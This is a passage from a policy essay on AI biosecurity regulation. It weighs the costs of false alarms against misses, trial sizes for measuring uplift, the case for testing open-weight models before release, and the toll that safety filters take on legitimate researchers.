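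The choice of rule should depend on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that a model gives dangerous uplift, *F* the cost of restricting a harmless model and *M* the cost of releasing a dangerous one without restrictions. Restriction is the better choice when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

Waiting until *p* reaches 95% makes sense only if a false alarm is 19 times as costly as a miss. Requiring developers to get *p* below 5% makes sense if a miss is 19 times as costly as a false alarm. For a weapon that could kill millions, the second ratio is much easier to defend. (A significance test doesn't measure *p* directly, but a demand for significant uplift before any restriction has a similar effect.)

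No trial can prove that uplift is zero, so asking developers to prove it isn't justified. If AI had no effect and about 5% of people succeeded, as with Active Site's three core tasks combined, a trial would need about 460 people in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling of the success rate, which is six times as many as took part in Active Site's trial. Ruling out a 50% increase would take about 1,350 in each group. A rule that puts the burden of proof on developers therefore has to state how much uplift is too much, and it will favour large companies, since few universities could pay for trials of that size.

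Peppin and colleagues' 2024 advice on how to study the problem has held up better than their reassurance about the risk. They knew of no study that connected a chatbot's information to the later steps of an attack. The Active Site trial has since tested part of that connection and found no significant benefit, which fits what they expected. But their account of the evidence on knowledge and planning is out of date, because novices with AI have since scored four times as high as novices without it on biology tasks done by computer. They also expected biological design tools to improve slowly for lack of data, but Kaelber's figures on protein design suggest faster progress.

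### From what could happen to what to restrict

Some arguments for restriction don't depend on an estimate of likelihood. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that after the Cambridge interviews, the researcher, Juelich, wrote that Boko Haram's use of AI "remains conventional" but should be a warning about chemical and biological weapons. Some former members had said that the group once considered mass-casualty weapons. The American intelligence agencies write that advances in biotechnology "could lead to novel biological threats". The 40,000 predicted toxic molecules are well known largely because of the same kind of reasoning. Statements that something could happen are easy to support, because a single example shows that it is possible.

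The strongest argument for acting on them is that some mistakes are permanent. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth 10 a year for five years, but there is a 20% chance that it is dangerous. If it is, it also does expected harm worth 40 for every year that people can use it. A year of either testing or use would reveal whether it is dangerous.

| Choice | If harmless (80%) | If dangerous (20%) | Average |
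|---|---|---|---|
| Release the weights now | 50 | −150 | 10 |
| Test for a year, then decide | 40 | 0 | 32 |
| Wait a year without testing, then release the weights | 40 | −120 | 8 |
| Release a closed model now, withdraw it if dangerous | 50 | −30 | 34 |

Releasing the weights immediately does more good than harm on average, so it would pass a simple cost-benefit analysis. But testing first is worth three times as much, because it avoids an irreversible mistake. This advantage disappears if the developer can withdraw the model, and waiting without testing is the worst choice. The case for precaution is therefore strongest for open-weight models, and it justifies delaying a release to collect evidence much better than it justifies a permanent ban.

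The usual objection is that if a possible catastrophe were enough to justify a restriction, there would be no limit on what to restrict. A biology degree, a textbook or a search engine could help someone make a weapon. Universities teach biology to huge numbers of students, and hardly anyone proposes that they stop. The same principle would also justify lifting restrictions, since they can contribute to a catastrophe too, for example by delaying a vaccine.

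Someone who accepts the objection can still take precautions, but they need at least a plausible route from the model to the harm and a rough idea of what benefits the restriction would take away. Here the sceptics' demand for precise threat models is most useful to people who disagree with them. It quickly rules out restricting biology degrees, since withholding them would sacrifice enormous benefits and remove very little of the risk.

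### What caution costs researchers

Toxins and medicines often come from the same research. Captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, came from work on a snake venom that makes blood pressure drop sharply. Several countries once considered botulinum toxin as a weapon, and doctors now use tiny doses of it to treat migraines. Anthropic deliberately let most of the venom and toxin work in its five cases through its filters, because it aims the filters at knowledge that would help novices make known weapons. Wider filters would have stopped more of that work, along with a good deal of drug research.

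Filters can also block far more legitimate users than malicious ones, because so few users intend harm. Suppose a million people ask a model about biology and ten of them intend harm. A filter that stops 90% of the ten and wrongly blocks 2% of everyone else would stop nine malicious users and block about 20,000 legitimate ones, or more than 2,000 for each malicious user stopped. Whether that is a good trade may depend on whether most of the legitimate users lose an hour or have to abandon their projects.

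Anthropic addresses this problem by offering its most capable biology models only to users it has verified. If verification exempted 90% of the legitimate users in the example, the filter would wrongly block about 2,000 people instead of 20,000. Verification should work well against a lone novice with no laboratory or employer. It offers less protection against the people in Anthropic's own cases, who were working scientists, some backed by credible institutions. It could also exclude honest researchers who lack such backing or live in countries where the company doesn't offer its services.
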